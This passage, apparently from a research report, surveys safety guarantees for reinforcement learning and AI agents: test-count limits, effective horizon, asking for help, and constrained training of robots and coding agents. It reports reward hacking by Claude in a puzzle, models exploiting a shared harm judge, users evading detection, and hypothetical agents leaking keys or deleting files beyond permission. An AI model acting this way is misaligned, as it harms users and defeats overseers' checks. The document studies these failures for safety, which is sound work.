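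Prinster and colleagues tested the cap in two settings. One was active learning, where a program chooses which data to collect next. They used datasets on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending, and added artificial constraints. The program started with 48 records and chose ten more. It kept violations at the 20% target while its predictions improved, sometimes by more than they did without the cap.

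The other test used a language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 tokens, as a stand-in for designing proteins. Over 20 rounds of DPO without a cap, the share of invalid sequences rose above 80%. The cap controlled this share, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap. Such a high tolerance makes sense when a failure only wastes a measurement. The software approximates the weights in the theorem because computing them exactly would take too long, so the guarantee does not strictly cover these runs.

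### Likelihood ratios over long responses

The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new model makes each token 10% more likely, the ratio is about 21 for 32 tokens, 13,800 for 100 tokens and 10⁴¹ for 1,000. With a cap of 10, the agent would accept a typical 100-token response about once in 1,400 draws. Prinster and colleagues also describe a sampling method that compares each draw only with the previous accepted one, but its output approaches the capped policy only gradually.

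Calibration also depends on coverage, because reweighting can't be used to estimate the harm in a response that the safe policy never produced. HC-RLHF avoids this problem by sampling from the candidate itself, but testing a robot this way would risk real collisions.

### What zero failures can show

When failures are rare, an exact binomial calculation gives a tighter limit on the failure rate than Hoeffding's inequality. If a model fails each test with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes all n, setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n.

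| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Expected failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | 0.01 |

A network that passes all 3,000 tests could still fail up to about 0.1% of the time, which is ten failures in 10,000 uses or a million in a billion. A single failure in the 3,000 tests raises that limit to 0.16%. Establishing the 0.1% limit with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 1.5 million tests without a failure.

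### Changed prompts and shared judges

These limits apply only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose a model fails on 5% of one kind of request, and such requests make up 1% of the test prompts. These failures alone contribute 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If a trick for misusing the model spreads and such requests grow to 40% of use, their contribution rises to 2 percentage points, although the model has not changed. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade detection, but leave the problem to future work. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such changes and recalibrating.

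The test also measures only the harm that its judge can recognise. If a classifier misses 90% of a new kind of harm, limiting detected harm to 0.1% of responses allows actual harm in 1% of them. HC-RLHF makes this worse by using the same cost model for training and testing, so new prompts would not expose an error that the candidate has learned to exploit. Developers would need an independent judge, ideally people who check at least a sample of the responses.

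### Testing again after a failure

Developers who get "No Solution Found" will usually change the model and try again. If they test 20 unsafe models independently, each with a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of accepting a bad policy over k rounds is at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ. With δ at 5%, the limit for ten rounds is therefore 50%, not 10%.

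Developers can correct for repeated attempts by making each test stricter. To keep the total error probability at 5% over 20 attempts, they can use δ = 0.25% for each test. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% then takes about 6,000 tests without a failure instead of 3,000. Developers can reuse the same prompts for every attempt if they learn only whether each model passed. If they read the failures and train the next model to avoid them, the prompts have become training data, and the developers need a new set.

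Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh analyse a version of their algorithm that discards the test data each time it accepts a policy. For practical use, they recommend a version that keeps the data, because they expect the larger test set to be worth the small bias. With that version, the strict guarantee holds only until the first change of policy.

### Harms too rare to sample

Even a model that almost always refuses a dangerous request may comply once in a million attempts. Sampling one response per prompt would rarely reveal this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead estimates each prompt's probability of producing harm, then predicts the highest probability in a larger set of prompts. If a fraction q of prompts exceeds a given level of risk, the chance of meeting at least one such prompt in n uses is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1 in 10,000 and 10,000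 uses, that is 63%. In a test with 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, estimates from 30% of the prompts reliably predicted this chance for the rest.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) goes further by fitting a curve to the highest risks in a small evaluation and extending it to deployments up to a thousand times larger. The paper suggests that the same curve could extend to billions of prompts, too many to test directly. Such a forecast can warn developers of a risk they have never observed, but it assumes that the curve keeps its shape and that future prompts resemble past ones. A held-out test needs only the second assumption. Developers can also search for prompts that cause harm. This may find a rare failure much sooner than random sampling, but it does not show how often the failure will occur in use.

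## Does the theory predict what deep reinforcement learning does?

Theory could help developers choose a training method and estimate how long training will take, which testing a finished network can't do. It could help even where its guarantees don't hold, if the problems it predicts will be hard are the ones deep networks fail on. The standard bounds on learning speed predict these failures poorly. A newer measure, the effective horizon, predicts them much better, but it concerns only reward, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test for safety constraints.

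### 155 games written out as tables

Most bounds depend on quantities that are unknown for a typical video game, such as its number of states. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, therefore built BRIDGE, a set of 155 problems with complete tables of states, actions, rewards and transitions. The problems come from 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen games and 33 small grid mazes. All are deterministic, so an action always has the same result in the same state. Some tables have tens of millions of states, and the researchers limited the length of some games to keep the tables from growing larger.

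Laidlaw and colleagues ran two standard deep algorithms on each problem for five million steps. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 problems. DQN, which learns Q-values with a network and explores by sometimes acting at random, found one in 117. They then compared the number of steps each algorithm needed with five theoretical bounds. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean the bound ranks the problems in exactly the right order of difficulty. The last column shows the factor by which the bound typically differed from PPO's actual number of steps.

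| What the bound depends on | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible action sequences | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion |
| Time for random play to try everything | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million |
| Number of steps ahead the agent must plan | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 |
| States × actions × steps (optimistic exploration) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 |

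The bound for optimistic exploration is the one most closely related to the tabular algorithms in earlier sections. It is about the right size but hardly distinguishes easy problems from hard ones, perhaps because PPO and DQN explore at random. The effective horizon ranks the problems about as well as using one deep algorithm's results to predict the other's, which gives a correlation of 0.77. It also correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed at all in 86% of cases, compared with 61% for always guessing "yes".

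### The effective horizon

The measure came from a surprising pattern in the tables. In 104 of the 155 problems, an agent acts optimally if it calculates the Q-values of a policy that acts entirely at random and then always takes the action with the highest value. PPO succeeded on 77% of those problems and on 29% of the others.

A simple algorithm called GORP (greedy over random policy) makes use of this. To choose its first action, GORP tries every sequence of k actions m times, acts at random for the rest of each episode, and averages the rewards. It keeps the first action of the best sequence, then chooses the second action in the same way, and so on. With A actions and T steps per episode, this takes T²·Aᵏ·m steps in total, which equals T²·A^H if

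H = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the smallest H, over all choices of k, for which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time.

Suppose the delivery robot must make ten left-or-right turns, and every sequence of turns leads somewhere different. If it earns a reward only when all ten turns are right, random driving after a correct first turn succeeds on average once in 512 tries. GORP needs hundreds of tries per turn, or a very large k, and H is between 9 and 10. But if the robot earns 1 for each correct turn until its first mistake, trying left and right once each is enough to show which is better, so k = 1, m = 1 and H = 1. These values are the same if the robot receives the whole sum at the end, because a wrong first turn still earns nothing.

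GORP needs 200 steps in the easy version and between 50,000 and 100,000 in the hard one. The bound for optimistic exploration is about 20,000 steps for both, because both have 1,023 junctions.

The bounds are still loose for real games. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million steps, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. The worst-case bound is much looser, at about 10²⁵ steps.

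The effective horizon predicted the benefit of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide the agent, less well. On 77 reshaped mazes, the predicted and actual changes in learning time had a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning-window bound did worse for PPO (0.20) but better for DQN (0.70). The effective horizon's predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, while predicting no change would have been wrong by factors of only 1.3 and 1.9. The effective horizon also ignores generalisation between similar states, and calculating it requires the full table, so developers can't use it to make forecasts for a new task.

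### Random outcomes and language models

*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to problems that involve chance. It gives each action in the BRIDGE problems a 25% chance of being replaced by a repeat of the previous one. Its algorithm, SQIRL, replaces GORP's averages with a network that learns from random play, and then looks a few steps ahead. The theorem requires the network to predict well on new data from the same source as its training data. This requirement is much easier to meet than that of a valid confidence set, and neural networks usually meet it in practice.

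SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 problems, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. PPO or DQN also solved every problem that SQIRL solved. SQIRL's learning time had a correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, while PPO's and DQN's had a correlation of 0.48 with each other. Each correlation covers only the problems that both algorithms solved. This evidence is less direct than the first study's, because it compares algorithms with one another instead of with a calculated bound. The researchers also tuned SQIRL separately for each problem.

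*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) later found the same pattern in a flaw of policies that come from conditioning a predictive model on reaching a goal. In small problems, the flaw was often severe where the estimated effective horizon was large.

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that the surprising pattern always holds when a language model answers mathematics problems and a checker marks each answer right or wrong. The random policy's Q-value for a token is the chance that choosing random tokens after it would produce a correct answer. This chance is positive only if a correct answer is still possible, so a model that always picks the token with the highest Q-value never makes a correct answer impossible.

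The training method ROVER favours tokens with high values of this kind. It raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's single-attempt score on three sets of competition problems by 8.2 percentage points over existing methods. But the theorem does not imply that the effective horizon is small. Random tokens almost never form a correct solution, so the task resembles the robot that gets no reward until its tenth correct turn. ROVER stores the values in the language model's own weights and relies on what the model learned in pretraining, which the theorem does not account for.

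### Constraint violation has no BRIDGE

A similar study of safety would take constrained problems with known tables and compare what the bounds predict with how far deep algorithms exceed their budgets. The existing bounds would probably do badly. The regret bound that Yu and colleagues prove for DOPE+ contains the term

H⁵S³A / (τ − c⁰)².

For a table with a million states, four actions, 100 steps per episode and a safety margin of 10, this term is 4 × 10²⁶, ignoring constants and logarithms. An episode can lose at most 100 units of reward, so the bound is uninformative for about the first 4 × 10²⁴ episodes. It also may not predict how regret changes with the safety margin. The bound grows as the margin shrinks, but regret fell slightly when Bura and colleagues tried baselines with smaller margins.

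The nearest thing to a test comes from Daneshmand and colleagues, who checked a bound behind SafeExplorer. It limits how much reward a robot loses when it runs without its recovery policy, but it does not limit falls. The loss is at most

2r/(1 − γ)² · β,

where r is the largest reward per step, γ is the discount factor and β is the share of time the robot spends outside its safe region when nothing intervenes. With r = 10 and γ = 0.99, the number in front of β is 200,000.

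The four-legged Go1 spent about 3.2% of its time outside the region, which gave a bound of 6,400 on its loss. The measured loss was 585, and the largest possible loss was about 10,000. For the Ant, the bound was 48 and the measured loss was about 9. Daneshmand and colleagues call the factor loose and rely only on the structure of the bound, which implies that a robot will lose less if it spends more time inside the region. Their results fit this, but the third robot provided no test of the bound because its region covered every state it could reach without falling.

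They also gave CPO and PPO-Lagrangian a budget of 0.05 falls per episode. Both met it on the half-cheetah but exceeded it on the Ant and Go1, by a factor of up to 19. Duality theory does not predict this difference, because it assumes that some policy meets the budget and that training can find it. Even SafeExplorer's policy, without its recovery policy, fell 0.12 times per episode on the Ant and 0.39 times on Go1, so the budget may have been unattainable on those two robots.

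### A guarantee with 10⁴⁷⁰ dimensions

Tabular bounds become far looser when the table has to represent language. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) proves bounds on a language model's lost reward and excess cost. The algorithm trains one model with DPO on people's judgements of helpfulness, then trains a second on judgements of harm, using the first for information about reward. It adjusts a Lagrange multiplier according to whether people rate the second model's responses as safe.

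The proof gives every pair of a prompt and a response its own dimension. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, each prompt has about 10⁴⁷⁰ dimensions. The bound on the error in a response's estimated cost grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, and is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons that include that response. If costs lie between −1 and 1, the bound falls below 1 only after more than 10⁴⁷¹ comparisons for each response the model uses. A version with exploration bonuses removes the dependence on coverage, but its bound still depends on the number of pairs.

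The theorem also requires a known limit on the multiplier, which sets how much reward the model must give up per unit of safety. Du and colleagues tune this limit in practice and note that developers can drop the restrictions the proof places on the policy. Their simplest version keeps the multiplier fixed.

The method still works well. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, it beat every alternative in the comparison. Beaver-v3, a Safe RLHF model with no such guarantee, scored better on another test set, although training it requires much more memory and three models instead of two. The derivation produced a useful training objective, but the size of the guarantee did not predict which model was better.

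### Do worst cases matter?

Critics of the theory point out that a bound must hold for the hardest problem in a class, while developers face particular problems that may be much easier. According to the workshop page for ARLET's *Aligning Reinforcement Learning Experimentalists and Theorists*, preparing for unlikely situations can produce algorithms that perform poorly on practical tasks. BRIDGE supports the premise that particular problems can be much easier than the worst case. PPO explores at random, which in the worst case takes a number of steps exponential in the length of the task, yet it solved most of the problems.

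But some tasks do resemble the worst case. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes one called Deep Sea, in which an agent descends an N-by-N grid and must move right at every step to reach a reward. Each move to the right has a small cost, so immediate rewards favor moving left. A random agent succeeds on average once in 2^N episodes. For N = 20, it has about a 1% chance of succeeding even once in 10,000 episodes. Osband and colleagues tested three deep algorithms on grids of up to 50 by 50. As exploration theory had predicted, only Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for efficient exploration, coped with the larger grids.

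Worst cases also matter when policy optimisation exploits mistakes in a learned reward. In a LessWrong summary of a 2025 conference paper with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others, Lukas asks when a low average error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below L. A distribution that includes every possible action is safe for a small enough ε, but the required ε is proportional to the probability of the rarest action. For one-step responses, if the rarest response has a probability of one in a billion and L = 0.1, the guarantee requires an average error below about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the range of rewards.

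For any fixed ε, a data distribution is unsafe if some bad policy uses only responses whose total probability in the data is below ε. The reward model can overrate all of those responses without exceeding its permitted error. Suppose ε is 1% and a chatbot could give harmful answers in 100 different languages or codes. Harmful answers in at least one of them must make up no more than 1% of the data. The paper proves that no data distribution is safe in such a case. The problem can still occur when training penalises departure from a reference policy, but only if the data covers the bad responses even more thinly.

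The researchers caution that their definition counts a distribution as unsafe if a single bad reward model fits the data, however unlikely training is to produce it. Deep learning often does better than this worst case, and they leave open how many of the failures seen in practice come from such reward models. The caveat is weaker when people are trying to misuse a model, because a user who tries one unusual language after another is searching for the case that the reward model got wrong, and the average case is a poor guide to what they will find.

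### False assumptions and impossible computations

The critics' second premise is that the theory's assumptions don't hold. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) shows that even the standard Atari benchmark does not fit a simple Markov decision process. Agents usually see four processed frames at a time, which do not contain the full state of the game. Many systems also clip rewards to between −1 and 1, so an agent can't tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. Two popular software libraries end an episode when the player loses a life and two others don't, and this choice can greatly change an algorithm's score.

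Castro wants researchers to state how each benchmark corresponds to the formalism rather than abandon it, because experimental results don't transfer reliably either. In one case, a new method appeared to beat an older one called Rainbow, but Rainbow came out well ahead once other researchers tuned it properly. *Towards Deployable RL* (2023) similarly finds the hype over both practice and theory largely unjustified.

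The third premise is that nobody can run the algorithms in the proofs. This is true of many methods for general function classes, including those that need the confidence sets discussed earlier. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) notes that another principled way to explore, sampling whole Q-functions from the plausible ones, is computationally intractable. Its algorithm randomises the learning updates instead. The premise is false for the tabular algorithms, which need only linear programs or dynamic programming, and for SQIRL, which runs on ordinary neural networks.

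Together, these premises show that developers should not treat most of the bounds as forecasts. The theory may still be relevant, because a bound can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still rank problems correctly.

### Practice often comes first

Defenders say that theory identifies the quantities that matter. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), theorists who study learning from fixed data find a problem that no algorithm can solve, add an assumption that excludes it, and then weaken the assumption until a new counterexample appears. Coverage emerged as a central quantity in this way, and it has proved useful for language models. Researchers found the effective horizon, however, by measuring real games before they proved anything about it. None of the four older bounds had contained the right quantity.

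Impossibility results are more useful for refuting claims of safety than for choosing methods. Theory is also defended because it rules out methods that cannot work, but a lower bound shows only that every algorithm fails on some problem in a class, which may not be the problem at hand. Anyone who had rejected random exploration because of its worst case would have missed most of the early successes of deep reinforcement learning. But if a developer argues that a chatbot is safe because its reward model has a low average error, a single counterexample refutes the argument, even if it is an unlikely one.

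Theory has also led to algorithms, including SOOPER, RepExp and χPO. But practical methods have often come first or performed better. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a tutorial on methods with strong guarantees, acknowledges that heuristics such as conservative Q-learning often outperform theoretically optimal algorithms when data coverage is poor. Osband and colleagues cite the history of neural networks as a warning. Much of the field turned away from them, partly because learning theory could not account for them, and returned only after they won on image benchmarks.

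Theory may still help explain why these methods fail. Jiang's talk *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Reinforcement Learning* discusses how to tell, from a fixed dataset, which of two candidate functions gives the true values of a policy's decisions. A version of this question stayed open for more than 20 years, and Jiang argues that its difficulty is closely related to the instability of deep reinforcement learning. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) still finds little, if any, work connecting sound principles for exploration to the heuristics in use.

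When theory explains a method only after people have used it, the delay matters more for safety than for reward. Developers could try random exploration on Atari games before anyone understood it, because a failed run wasted only computer time. If a failed run causes a collision or leaks a password, a later explanation comes too late to prevent the harm.

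## Which assumptions fail when a foundation model acts in the world?

The theory of constrained Markov decision processes assumes that the agent observes the state and receives a signal for every harm. It also assumes that the environment follows fixed probabilities, that the agent can start again after each episode, and that no mistake ruins later episodes. A foundation model that edits real files or moves real objects can violate all of these assumptions in one ordinary task. Letting the agent ask for help is a partial remedy for irreversible mistakes, but the proven upper bounds on the number of questions grow very quickly with the complexity of what the agent observes.

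### One bug fix, five broken assumptions

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of coding agents that must fix a login bug in a private repository without exposing API keys, sending proprietary code outside the company, changing the production configuration or deleting tests.

Constrained reinforcement learning usually assumes that someone has already turned the safety rule into a cost or a label, as Li and colleagues point out. That assumption can fail when agents work together. Suppose an agent working on a software patch copies a secret key into a message to another agent. If the patch works and the final report doesn't mention the key, a check of the output records zero cost. If OptPess-LP recorded zero cost for every such leak, its statistical confidence that leaking was safe would steadily increase.

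The agents also don't observe the full state. They act on the text in their context, which is a partial record of the repository and its rules. When an agent summarises earlier work, a ban on deleting files outside the login module may turn into an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. The dynamics aren't fixed either, because other people change the repository while the agents work. A command that was harmless in a hundred earlier runs may now delete something the live service needs, but its visit count is still 100 and its margin of error is still small.

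Developers can restore deleted files from a backup, but that doesn't make a leaked key secret again. A budget of 0.01 leaks per task would allow ten leaks in a thousand tasks, and a single leak may let an attacker copy the customer database.

A robot washing a cup faces similar problems. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a camera can show the cup's shape but not its weight or friction, and that a grip that works on one cup may not work on another. Each real attempt takes time and often human effort, and a failure may break the cup.

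Li and colleagues propose that a separate program check every critical action against a signed list of current rules and permissions, instead of relying on the agents to remember the rules. The agent that writes the patch could change files only in the login folder, and the program would block a command to delete the login test. This safety filter for software would guarantee that critical actions obey the listed rules, but it would not prevent harms that the rules don't cover. For the guarantee to hold, every critical action must go through the program, and the program must correctly identify each action's effects.

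### Exploring only where return is possible

One way to handle irreversible harm is to avoid actions the agent can't undo. Exploration theory often assumes ergodicity, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They define safety as keeping the ability to return, and their algorithm chooses an exploratory policy from a set guaranteed to preserve that ability. The algorithm considers only some of the safe policies, so it may miss better ones.

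Suppose a Mars rover can drive down slopes of up to 30 degrees but climb only 20. A crater with 25-degree walls is a trap, because the rover can drive in safely but can't climb out. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) has the rover start from places known to be safe and explore outwards as it learns about the terrain. This method gives similar guarantees with less computation, but only for finite problems without randomness.

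A coding agent under this rule could edit files on a separate branch, because version control can restore them, but could never send an email or publish a release. Being able to return also does not guarantee safety, since a delivery robot can knock someone over and still drive back to its charging station.

### Heaven or Hell

An agent's problem is harder when some useful actions can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with two actions, one that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever. The agent can't tell in advance which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0, an agent that chooses at random gets, in expectation, about half a million units less over a million steps than one that chooses correctly, and no algorithm can do better without further assumptions.

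Some theorists avoid this result by redefining regret to compare the agent with a good policy that starts from whatever state the agent has reached. Once the agent is in Hell, every action is equally bad, so it has no further regret. By this measure, a coding agent that leaks the customer database and then writes tidy code has low regret.

Other theorists assume that the agent knows enough to avoid the trap. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) lists what two such results require: a known policy that satisfies the constraints with a margin, periodic resets, and observed safety costs, none of which the coding agents have.

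The remaining option is a mentor who can tell the agent what to do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines a mentor with an agent that is pessimistic about what it doesn't know. According to Plaut and colleagues, the reward guarantees in this line of work use the forgiving definition of regret.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves a regret bound without assuming that the agent can reset or that the world is free of traps. The agent draws a still-plausible hypothesis, plans as if it were true, and delegates some actions to an advisor. The advisor need not be an expert. Plaut and colleagues explain that the agent can approach the best possible reward if the advisor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. But the proof covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the bound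 grows in proportion to the number of states.

### A theorem about asking for help

Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same state twice. Each state is a point in n dimensions, and the agent takes T steps without a reset. It never observes a reward and learns only from the mentor's answers.

1. **Predict.** It predicts the mentor's action by a weighted vote among the policies that the mentor might be following.
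2. **Compare.** It measures the distance to the nearest earlier state where it asked for help and the mentor took that same action.
3. **Ask if the state is unfamiliar.** If the distance is more than ε, the agent asks, follows the mentor's answer and remembers it.
4. **Otherwise, act.** The agent takes the predicted action.

At random steps, the agent also asks the mentor in order to correct the weights. The main theorem bounds the reward the agent loses relative to the mentor by a quantity of order

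L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ),

and the number of questions by one of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ).

Both totals grow more slowly than T, so the average loss and the share of steps with a question go to zero. D is the greatest distance between states the agent visits, and the bound uses the expected value of Dⁿ. The other symbols come from the assumptions:

- The agent observes the full state and can measure distances between states exactly.
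- If the mentor's action in one state is copied in another at distance x, the probabilities of what happens next change by at most Lx. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation.
- The mentor follows some policy in a known class, whose richness is measured by its VC dimension, d.
- The next state is not too predictable, as measured by σ. If it can be fully predictable, as it often is in software, the class must satisfy a stricter condition called finite Littlestone dimension.

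The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the damage each can do. Take n = 1 and a million steps, with L, d, σ and D all equal to 1. The algorithm sets ε to 0.001 and asks the mentor for help at random about once in 32 steps. Ignoring constants, it makes about 360 wrong predictions in familiar states. Each time, it copies an action that the mentor took in a state at most 0.001 away, so the mistake changes what happens next with probability at most 0.001. Over 360 mistakes, these probabilities add up to at most 0.36. Any such change could ruin the rest of the run, so the agent may lose up to 36% of the possible reward. With n = 2, the same calculation gives a bound of 125%, which is uninformative.

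With more dimensions, the agent also has to ask many more questions, because it needs a remembered answer close to every state it meets. The table shows the main term of the bound.

| Dimensions | Steps with a question, out of a million | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

### What a language-model agent would need

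A language model's internal representation has thousands of dimensions, so the bound would allow the model to query the mentor at almost every step. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial dataset could greatly reduce the number of queries, because the mentor's answers would no longer have to cover the whole space. Pretraining might serve this purpose, but the theorem doesn't account for it.

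The agent would also need a measure of distance under which nearby situations call for the same action. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. The commands to empty a test database and a production database may differ by one word, so after the agent has asked about the first, an ordinary text-similarity measure could treat the second as familiar. A better measure would depend on an action's effects, but the agent is uncertain about those effects.

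The mentor must see what the agent is about to do and answer before the agent acts, but a developer who has to approve half a million commands may stop reading them. The theorem also compares the agent only with the mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless developer may be just as careless.

Developers can still use the idea without the theorem. They can list actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and require approval for each. The agent then asks when the stakes are high instead of when it is unsure, so nobody has to measure its uncertainty. However, the list protects only against the actions that someone thought to include.

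### SafeVLA restores the assumptions in simulation

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Without a safety constraint, they can fail in simple ways. The project page *pku safevla* describes a robot that found the bed it was looking for but got stuck on a door handle and kept colliding with it for over 20 seconds.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language-action model under a cost budget, using a Lagrange multiplier. Its rules detect five kinds of danger: getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that have gone out of view, damaging fragile objects nearby, knocking over precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment. Each violation adds a cost of 1. If a violation unfolds over several steps, *SafeVLA* assigns the whole cost to the last step and leaves a better way of assigning it to future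 work.

They drew on 150,000 simulated indoor scenes and compared SafeVLA with FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes the robot model for task success alone.

| Task | SafeVLA, success | FLaRe, success | SafeVLA, cost | FLaRe, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 86.5% | 82.2% | 1.9 | 12.4 |
| Pick up an object | 92.8% | 91.2% | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| Find it and pick it up | 63.7% | 60.5% | 8.1 | 43.4 |

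Total cost fell by 84%, and the success rate rose by about three percentage points on average. This is a large improvement, but it does not guarantee safety. The simulator detects every violation the rules describe, resets the scene after each attempt and keeps the physics fixed, so the training setting is close to a real CMDP. None of these conditions holds in a home. Even in simulation, violations were still common on the hardest task, where the cost was 8.1.

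*SafeDojo* (2026) also avoids dangerous exploration in the real world, but it trains inside a learned video model that predicts future safety costs. Its results therefore depend on whether the video model predicts the accidents that would happen in the real world.

### Can the robot still avoid harm from here?

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) criticises SafeVLA for limiting only the expected total cost. Its method instead estimates how bad the worst future moment will be if the robot does its best to stay safe. In the earlier staircase example, the robot had done no harm yet but could no longer stop before the edge. Its worst future moment was a fall, so ShieldVLA should already class such a state as unsafe.

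Training uses only the task reward in states where this estimate indicates that safety is still achievable. In other states, it ignores the task reward and pushes the model towards safer actions. A multiplier still responds to the cost budget, but it affects training only in the states classed as unsafe.

ShieldVLA doesn't need a simulator to supply the costs. In its navigation tests, another vision model rates each camera frame on factors such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the room to manoeuvre. Developers label each attempt as a whole as safe or unsafe, and use these labels to calibrate the ratings. Across five navigation and manipulation settings, ShieldVLA's average cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

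The proof that repeated updates to the estimate converge to a single answer holds only for a table. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that errors in the network and the ratings carry over into the estimate, and they report safety only as a measured result. Their finished model runs without a safety filter. *VLSA* (2025) objects more generally that after constrained training, a robot's behaviour still depends on the model's outputs, with no explicit limit while it operates.

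Another approach is to undo mistakes early. *SafeLoop* (2026) monitors a robot model and makes the robot retrace its path when the risk rises. For one model tested on 24 simulated tasks, it cut the share of attempts that endangered the robot's body from 22.9% to 5.7%, while the success rate stayed at about 68%. In a comparison with a simpler monitor that only stops the robot, SafeLoop had fewer hazards to objects (6.8% against 10.7%) but slightly more to the robot's body (5.2% against 4.7%). Retracing helps only if the monitor reacts before the robot does irreversible damage.

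### Learning the rules from one-bit warnings

A language model can try to infer costs that nobody has written down. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tests this on small grid puzzles with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. In one puzzle, the direct route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it stays forever. This route earns a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while a short detour earns 43 on both.

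The model's weights never change. It plans its moves and receives one bit after each step indicating whether the step was dangerous. After three attempts, it writes rules for itself based on the warnings, and it repeats this for three rounds. In the box puzzle, it inferred that the danger depended on the direction of the push. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with a median of zero warnings in all five puzzles.

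Reflecting on reward alone could make behaviour worse. In a boat-racing puzzle, Claude took the safe direction by default and got a hidden score of 20. After three rounds of reflection without warnings, its median hidden score was −10, because its reasoning had led it to exploit the reward.

Gallego also added false alarms. When half of all safe steps triggered one, the hidden score fell by only 15% on average. But in a puzzle about behaving well without a supervisor, a false-alarm rate of 20% reduced the score from 41 to 17, no better than with no warnings. Gallego didn't test missed dangers, which may be worse because nothing prompts the model to write a rule when it gets no warning.

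The method states its goal in the form of a CMDP, which is to maximise reward while keeping expected warnings at zero. It relies on a language model's reasoning instead of solving the optimisation problem, so none of the CMDP guarantees carry over. The model also has to do something dangerous before it can learn the rule, which is acceptable in a puzzle that restarts but not in the case of the leaked key.

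*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model write three to five safety rules before it acts. The method then generates several candidate actions, combines and alters them, and picks one that another model judges to be safe and effective. In simulated tasks with software tools, it reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour by GPT-4, now an old model, from 22% to 7%, with a small loss of helpfulness. The method doesn't require harm to happen first, but the model can write rules only for dangers it thinks of.

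### Optimising the prompt under several budgets

*CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) applies Lagrangian training to an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task. Developers set a separate budget for each requirement, such as the number of tool calls, the length of the prompt or the rate of safety violations. Each requirement has a multiplier that rises while the best prompts exceed its budget. A language model rewrites the prompt, and the multipliers affect which prompts are kept and which problems the next rewrite should address.

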